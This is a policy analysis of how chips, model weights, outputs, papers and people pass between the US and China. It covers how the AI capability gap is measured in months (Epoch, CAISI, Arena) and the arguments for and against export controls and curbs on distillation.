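# How technology transfer and knowledge sharing affect the spread of AI capabilities between states

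## What passes between states and how the gap is measured

The United States and China produce nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. American developers have led since at least 2023, with Chinese developers some months behind. Chinese companies train models on American-designed chips, and American start-ups download Chinese models. A leading state can withhold its chips, models and knowledge from a follower or share them. The policy question is how much withholding them delays the follower and how much sharing them helps it catch up sooner.

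### What goes into a model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights start out more or less random. In training, computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Later, developers give the model tasks such as programming problems and reinforce whatever led to good answers. Training takes computing power (chips and machine time), data, methods, and people skilled enough to choose among the methods and work out why a training run has gone wrong.

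Computing power is the easiest of these to count. In 2025 Anthropic, a leading US developer, spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. But models with similar capabilities can take very different amounts of computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that the US model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released that December, took about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, yet the two scored within a point of each other on Epoch's capability index. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but it would have to be over a hundred times too high to close the gap. DeepSeek made up for the difference in some other way. It could have relied on its own research,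 other people's published research, or training on the outputs of better models, but test scores don't show which.

### What can pass, and what the receiver still needs

| What passes | Usual route | What the receiver must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sale, resale, smuggling | Data, methods, people, electricity |
| Rented computing power | A contract with a data centre abroad | Data, methods, people |
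| Weights | Publication or theft | Enough chips to run the model |
| Outputs | Using a rival's model, often on a large scale | A model to train on them, and chips |
| Code and papers | Publication, leaks | Chips, data, and practice in making the method work |
| People | Hiring, or researchers returning home | Nearly everything except what they know |

Model weights are the most complete form of transfer. When a developer publishes them, creating an open-weight model, anyone with enough chips can run and adapt the model without repeating the training. A model's outputs transfer less. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, a technique called distillation, but this doesn't give it the stronger model's weights. The knowledge people carry is harder to specify because much of it is tacit knowledge, or skill gained by practice that no document fully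 conveys.

Governments usually try to stop these transfers with export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. These laws developed around physical goods shipped across borders. They fit rented computing power poorly because the customer uses the chips over the internet without importing anything.

Technology transfer here means passing specific goods, files or knowledge from one actor to another, by sale, gift, publication, hiring or theft. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to new actors by any route. It can happen without transfer, as when engineers in Beijing develop a capability through their own experiments. A shipment of chips that sits unused in a warehouse has been transferred, but no capability has spread. Transfer can also run from follower to leader. When the US government wanted to test GLM-5.2,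 a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), its evaluators downloaded the weights from a public website.

The distinction matters because a measured gap shows only diffusion. To know what a given transfer contributed, one would have to compare the gap with what it would have been without the transfer, which nobody observes. Politicians still make claims about it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models published in November, found that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". That may be right, but measuring the gap could not establish it alone.

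### Counting in months

Epoch AI maintains the most widely cited measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. A fitting procedure estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The scale has no natural zero. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

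Epoch AI converts score gaps into time. For each day, it finds the best Chinese model available and measures how long it has been since the leading US model was at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was longest with GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The scores used for this average end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

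Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. That is above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Epoch's rule gives a gap of about five months on the day Kimi K2.6 was released.

A related series compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are not released. Because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading US models are closed, it also roughly tracks the gap between the two countries. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Edwards and Emberson re-estimated the index many times on resampled data and used a lenient rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at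 least 5% of the resamples. When they required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Their other result, an average difference of eight ECI points, supports the same conclusion. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace eight points take almost seven months. Four, six and seven months are therefore all defensible readings of the same scores, so readers who see a single number in a headline need to know which rule produced it.

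All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two would be equal only if both sides kept advancing at the same pace. A government deciding whether to withhold something arguably wants to know the forward-looking gap, but most published estimates give the backward-looking one because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

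### The US government's method

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

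p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), come out as e raised to the power θ − δ, so a given rise in θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI then stretches θ onto a more convenient scale, on which 200 points triple the odds.

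On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 3 to the power 2.3, or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, and even with both margins at their extremes, GPT-5.5's success rate on that task stays between 90% and 94%.

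The same calculation shows why hard tests matter. On a task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time. On a task that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99% of the time, so the two models would score almost the same on a test made up of such tasks.

To express the gap in months, CAISI scored 35 models on 16 benchmarks, fitted a trend line through each country's successive best models, and measured the horizontal distance between the lines. A simpler comparison gives a similar gap, since V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek had reported from its own figures that V4 was on par with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

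### Eight months, or 2.7%?

In the same spring, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, stated that the gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its evidence came from Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 the top US model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 2.7%, with 1,503 points to 1,464.

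The percentage lead in Arena ratings means very little because the ratings, like the chess ratings they imitate, have an arbitrary starting point. Adding a thousand points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing a single vote. The same calculation on CAISI's scores would put GPT-5.5 57% ahead of DeepSeek V4. On the chess scale, a 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the American model in about 56 comparisons out of 100, which is close. But Arena measures which answers people prefer to their own questions, many of which either model can handle, while CAISI measured whether a model could finish difficult work.

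CAISI's results test by test show where its eight months come from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | Yes |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | Largely not |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81% | 74% | Yes |
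| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 79% | 74% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | Yes |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% | Yes |

Three tests account for most of the gap, and on the other six V4 is within seven percentage points. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests. Their tasks are not on the open internet, so developers cannot train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune a model until it does well on them. The usual explanation for V4's mixed results is that Chinese developers focus more on doing well on public tests. Edwards and Emberson lean towards this explanation for open-weight models in general.

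It cannot be the whole explanation, though. V4 did worst on the hacking test, which CAISI describes as public, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics tests can no longer show a gap because every strong model scores above 95%. V4's weakness is at least partly in long, difficult tasks that require a model to act, whether or not those tasks have been published. DeepSeek's report left out all three tests on which V4 fell far behind.

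Stanford HAI acknowledges problems with its own evidence. Its report cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, and a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks at rates from 2% to 42%.

### The objections to CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". That suspicion is reasonable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and NIST's 2025 announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek included a promise that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". An agency with that mission has a motive to find American models ahead, and it could favor them in a private test that outsiders cannot inspect.

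CAISI's answer is its procedure. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing results, ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it had set the model up properly. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 cost less to run than the comparable US model on five of seven tests. Two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the model's scores would have been 5–10% lower.

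Outsiders still cannot check PortBench. But Epoch AI, which is not a government body, finds a lag of similar size using different benchmarks and a different fitting method, and this is better evidence against a rigged result than anything CAISI can offer itself.

The statistical methods are also open to some doubt. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this family of methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six common benchmarks. The methods come from exam statistics, which assume many students and few questions, whereas AI testing has few models and thousands of questions. The paper found that the estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or the models are close in ability. CAISI's 35 models are a small sample. The simulations do not show that its ranking is wrong,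 and a difference of 460 points is far larger than the stated margins, but small differences on such scales should carry little weight.

The Decoder also objected to CAISI's trend. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, shows it roughly constant. The choice of units may explain some of this difference. A seven-month lag equals about eight ECI points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, but only three and a half when it rises by six, which is Epoch's rate for models that do not work through a problem at length before answering. When progress speeds up, a follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, similarly says that the gap is fewer months than before but that each month now represents more progress.

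### Estimates from the second half of 2026

The summer's releases lowered most estimates of the gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be level with a US model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In July, Kimi K3 debuted at the top of Arena's ranking for front-end coding, ahead of the newest American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its title from that result. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up.

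The measured gap again depends on the choice of benchmarks. Kimi K3 can fairly be said to have caught up in coding, but not overall. On the Artificial Analysis index, 58% of which consists of tests of agents and short coding problems, scaling01 put the model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 falls between those of US models released on 5 February and 5 March 2026, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90% range for that score is 153.9 to 158.2, which corresponds to a lag of between about seven months and just under three, based on Epoch's scores for US models. Kimi K3 also trailed a seven-month-old US model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes cyber tests in which it did markedly worse than the frontier.

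Later estimates also vary. A report by the browser maker Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months in a report covered by Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a performance difference of about 3%, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) had reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June. Neither percentage can be converted into months without a rate of progress. The newest estimate, reported on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), is that the gap may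 instead widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Models nobody outside can test

Nearly all these estimates count from a model's release date, but developers have their models before then. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. If US companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the measured one by the difference. In scaling01's view, US companies do hold theirs back longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month.

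Counting a stronger unreleased model can also leave the backward-looking gap unchanged. By scaling01's conversion, Mythos Preview has an ECI of about 161. Including it doesn't change Kimi K3's lag of four to five months, because other US models had already passed Kimi K3's level by March. It does change the forward-looking gap. If the trend up to July continues, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, which is 11 months (90% range roughly nine to 14) after Mythos Preview was announced.

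How much this matters depends on what the lead is used for. Companies choosing a product can only buy released models, so those are the right comparison for them. A participant in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argued that in a race where AI systems help to build their successors, what matters is the best model each side has in-house. No public index measures the gap between in-house models.

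## How capabilities spread without deliberate transfer

Even if the United States sold China no chips, published no research and kept every secret, Chinese developers would eventually reach today's American capabilities, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. The time this would take is the longest delay that a ban on transfers could achieve, and a transfer is worth only the part of that time it saves them.

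### Two effects of falling costs

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, and better methods need fewer operations for the same result. They write the relationship as

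p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing power for training, f_h converts money into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve with time.

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described the same two effects earlier for training data.

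Suppose a leader spends $100 million a year on training its best model, a follower spends $25 million, and efficiency doubles every year.

| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | The leader's $100 million does what this sum did in year 0 | The follower's $25 million does what this sum did in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $200 million | $50 million |
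| 2 | $25 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $800 million | $200 million |

After two years the follower can afford the leader's first model, but by then the leader's budget buys what $400 million bought at the start. The follower stays two years behind while the budgets stay the same. The lag is the time efficiency gains take to make up the difference in budgets. With a fourfold difference and efficiency doubling each year, that is log 4 / log 2 = 2 years.

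Real efficiency gains are probably faster, but they are hard to measure. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that better methods and data reduce the computing power needed for a fixed capability tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, based on the model that has so far reached each level of capability with the least computing power.

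A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present position in seven months if both raised their spending 3.5-fold a year, Epoch's figure for the growth of training costs. The follower needs ten times the effective computing power it has today, and the combined gains from spending, chips and methods (3.5 × 1.49 × 10) would increase each side's effective computing power about 52-fold a year. Using the ends of Ho's range instead of his best guess gives five months or 12.

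Seven months is also the average lag Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Ho attributes part of the measured efficiency gain to training on other models' outputs. The tenfold figure therefore already includes some transfer from leaders to followers. A follower cut off from all transfer would progress more slowly, but nobody has measured by how much.

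### Why the leader can stay ahead

The table assumes that budgets stay constant and both sides get every efficiency gain. Dropping either assumption usually helps the leader. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. Leaders also keep methods to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

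Better methods may also do more for large developers than for small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that methods became over 3,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for developers at the frontier, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for developers training with 10¹⁶ operations.

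That is a long way to extrapolate from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million weights. And 10¹⁶ operations is a tiny training run, so the handicap for a company like DeepSeek is probably much milder. Still, a follower short of chips may get less out of the same idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model of an extreme case, in which better methods raise capability only up to a limit set by the developer's computing power.

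Data on released models broadly fit this picture. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of computing power from that of shared methods and of each company's own methods. Computing power accounted for roughly 80–90% of the best models' performance, but methods mattered far more for models below the frontier. Among major developers, the computing power needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold.

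Mertens and colleagues conclude that no country is likely to keep the lead without superior access to computing power. This holds on average, but individual models vary widely. They found that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold, which makes it less surprising that DeepSeek-V3.2 could match Grok 4 with under a hundredth of the computing power. They also count the use of stronger "teacher" models among a company's own methods, so their figures, like Ho's, combine the effects of invention and distillation.

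### When the lead stops mattering

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further spending could improve on that only slightly. Near a ceiling, efficiency gains barely improve the leader's performance but can still improve a follower's considerably. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued more generally in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that, because of diminishing returns, developers with limited budgets will end up with models close to the best.

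Members of the same research group have since qualified that claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, let the leader's effective computing power grow by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a. If both start from C₀, their performance after t years differs by

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

where P is whatever measure of performance one has chosen. If P has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the difference always shrinks to zero in the end, even though the leader's advantage in computing power keeps growing. If P has no upper limit, the difference normally disappears only when P grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

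Whether a lead lasts can depend on the unit used to measure it. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard estimate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much computing power. If the leader always has that advantage, it makes half as many errors as the follower. But the gap in percentage points shrinks as both improve. It is ten points when the follower gets 20% of steps wrong and the leader 10%, and one point when they get 2% and 1% wrong.

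But a long task can fail at any step. If errors are independent, the leader's model at first has an even chance of finishing a task of about seven steps, and the follower's model has the same chance with a task of about three. At the later error rates, those lengths rise to 69 and 34 steps. A government that wants documents translated could reasonably stop caring who leads, but the lead would still matter to one that wants a model to run a month-long research project. The lead also stays valuable in direct contests, such as financial trading, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

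Other capabilities matter as soon as a model reaches a fixed threshold. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't remove the danger. The leader reaches the threshold first and may be alone there for a while. Then the access effect brings the same capability to smaller developers and eventually to individuals. The leader's further progress helps only if it produces defenses, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always will in biology.

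Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can sustain a lasting gap where more performance is always worth having, but only delay the follower where a fixed level of performance is enough. The delay could still be long, because the gap widens before it narrows on every measure with a ceiling, and the mathematics does not establish when the narrowing begins.

### How GPT-3 spread

The most detailed history of a language model's spread is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for the research organization Rethink Priorities. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Seven months later, DeepMind, another leading laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, though it published nothing about the model for another year. The first comparable model with available weights, Meta's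 OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, and researchers had to apply for the weights.

The two delays had different causes. DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the data. Cottier thinks it lacked only the knowledge that models like GPT-3 would be so useful, which it got from OpenAI's success. He estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to make the discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

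For most other developers, the main obstacle was computing power. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on it in total, with $12 million going to the final training run and the rest to experiments and failed attempts. For a typical project of this kind, computing power cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as the raw data. Both ratios are very uncertain, but even at the low ends of his ranges, computing power cost three times as much as salaries and seven times as much as the data.

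The next obstacle was the need for skilled engineers, who could partly make up for a lack of money. With about $2 million for computing power, a developer would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it would have had room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years' full-time experience between them would have been enough.

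OPT-175B is another example of the access effect. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost two years earlier. Much of the saving came from Nvidia's newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up other developers, followed by donated computing power and free software for training large models. Small groups benefited most from what others published. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, by about two months, but delayed Meta by only two weeks. OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, and Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly.

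The 23 months therefore measure spread with some transfer. OpenAI withheld the weights but published the method, and Meta built on published code and papers. Without those, Meta would presumably have taken longer. Cottier's estimates are rough, often uncertain by a factor of ten, and come from a handful of cases in one field. He left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have played a part.

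### What has changed since

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, rather than 23. One reason is that developers now expect larger models to be worth building, as DeepMind concluded from GPT-3, and they watch each other closely. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several competitors followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Ho compares the competitors' progress to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown that it was possible.

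Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's models, though Cottier did not examine this as a way to catch up. Ho judges that this training reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

Other changes slow followers down. Leading companies publish much less about their methods, as Cottier expected. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, making it much more expensive to compete. In 2020 a developer with enough money could buy the chips it needed, but a Chinese developer now also has to get around export controls. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that imitation hasn't removed their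 need to test what works.

### Several routes at once

A follower rarely depends on a single way of catching up. Suppose it could succeed through its own research, by training on the leader's outputs, or by recruiting people who know the leader's methods. Suppose too that these efforts are independent and have constant success rates of 0.40 a year for research, 0.30 for training on outputs, and 0.25 for recruitment. These rates are invented for illustration. On its own, research would take an average of 1/0.40 = 2.5 years, training on outputs 3.3 years, and recruitment 4 years.

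The chance that none of them has succeeded after t years is

e^(−0.40t) × e^(−0.30t) × e^(−0.25t) = e^(−0.95t)

The rates add up to 0.95, so the expected wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. If the leader cuts off access to its outputs completely, the total rate falls to 0.65 and the wait lengthens to 1/0.65, or about 1.54 years. The leader gains just under six months, and the follower's chance of catching up within a year falls from 61% to 48%.

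Strictly enforcing one control adds more delay when fewer other channels are open. For example, if the leader had already stopped recruitment, cutting off its outputs would lengthen the wait by almost 13 months, from 1.43 years to 2.5.

In practice the follower will react. It can move engineers from collecting the leader's outputs to working on its own research. If that recovers half of the lost rate, the total rate is 0.80, the wait is 1.25 years, and the leader gains less than two and a half months. If it recovers all of the lost rate, the leader gains nothing. Cottier's finding that skilled staff could partly make up for a small budget suggests that followers have some room to adjust in this way.

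The leader's gain is larger than the simple sum if the routes depend on one another. A developer may use a rival's outputs as data for its own research, so losing access to them would also slow that research. If the rate for research dropped from 0.40 to 0.25, the total rate would be 0.50 and the wait would be two years. The leader would gain over 11 months, about twice as much as when the routes are independent.

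Computing power is the clearest case because every route needs it. Researchers need it to run experiments, developers need it to train models on a rival's outputs, and recruits need it to apply what they know. If a shortage of chips halved all three rates, the wait would double to 2.1 years. This calculation does not establish whether export controls cause a shortage that severe.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if better methods show their full advantage only in large training runs, trying to hold them back while computing power keeps growing will mostly fail, because even a crude version of a much better method will visibly beat the old one. Limiting computing power also slows progress in methods. Based on the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as computing power grew,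 but would have doubled about every 13 months if computing power had stayed fixed at a small amount.

The rates would not stay constant either. For a fixed capability, the follower's own research becomes more likely to succeed each year because of the access effect. If the rate for research doubled to 0.80 while the others stayed the same, cutting off the leader's outputs would delay the follower by two and a half months instead of six.

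## The case for denying rivals access

Denial means keeping chips, model weights, model outputs or knowledge from a rival state. It can only delay China, but its advocates think the delay is worthwhile.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the case at length by describing two versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has not tightened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic would gain commercially if Chinese competitors fell behind, but people outside the company also hold most of the argument's five premises.

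1. China lacks something it cannot soon make for itself. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that computing power is China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race". Feith is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.
2. The United States and its allies can withhold it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls blocking chips and chip-making tools "a simple but extremely effective measure".
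3. A delay of months matters. Anthropic expects states to field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years", and expects AI models to help build their successors.
4. The leader will use the time well. Amodei wants democracies to spend it on "building powerful AI more carefully".
5. The gain is larger than the cost. Amodei sees "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the years that matter most.

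The conclusion depends on all five, though strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. A short delay may be enough to justify denying access if doing so has very few drawbacks.

### China's shortage of chips

China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy, as Feith and Anthropic both grant, but it lacks chips. Feith cites an estimate that American production of AI chips in 2026 will equal 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, while China's Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1–2% as much. China also lacks the machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep the machines out of China.

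Critics answer that withholding chips gives China a stronger reason to make its own and to find AI methods that need fewer chips. According to an essay in Lawfare, scarcity also makes Chinese companies more dependent on their government for resources, and so more willing to follow its priorities.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes many experiments, which also need computing power.

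Feith's examples show that China pursues industrial policy without export controls to prompt it, but they don't show that controls add nothing to its efforts. The examples can also be used against his argument, because in them China succeeded in making what it set out to make.

Amodei's version of the premise is easier to defend because it covers only a limited period. He thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI will very likely fall within those years. If he is right, it hardly matters whether Huawei catches up in the late 2030s. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects that timetable in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that human-level AI is two years away. He argues that if AI takes a decade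 or more to affect national power, the benefits of chip controls shrink and the risk that they create an independent Chinese chip industry grows.

### Whether the chips can be kept out

Feith's own testimony provides some of the best evidence against the second premise. He cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. For about a year, a gap in the rules apparently let their subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips outright. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounted at the Council on Foreign Relations.

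Advocates of denial read these facts as proof of how much China needs American chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in April that the United States had not "fully leveraged" this dependence. But the same facts show that the controls have let a great many chips through since 2022.

The advocates answer that the gaps are specific and Congress can close them. Feith wants Congress to pass six bills that together cover direct chip sales, chip-making machines, rented computing power, smuggling, distillation, and Chinese equipment in subsidised American factories. Anthropic asks for larger enforcement budgets and a law stating plainly that distillation attacks, in which a company uses deception to collect outputs from a rival's model, are illegal. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), targeted rented computing power in November with a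 rule meant to stop Chinese customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls.

Better enforcement does not solve the problem of Chinese retaliation. Feith reports that the administration shelved a rule extending restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Another Lawfare essay points out that China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, which American export lists cannot change.

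Model outputs are harder to withhold than chips because any paying customer can save a model's answers and train on them. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, therefore thinks a ban on this practice, known as distillation, would be unenforceable. He would instead punish fraud by sanctioning companies that set up networks of fake accounts and systems to avoid detection, but not companies that train on deliberately open models. The Trump administration has made a similar distinction, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

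Fedasiuk expects stopping these attacks to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, because Chinese developers also do serious research of their own. Others think copying explains far more of that progress. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers that Chinese developers are repeating a cycle of distillation because their models stay a few months behind American ones. That inference is weak, because a constant difference in budgets would also produce a steady lag.

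### What a delay is worth

Anthropic's best example is hacking. Its model Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Instead, defenders got it first, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

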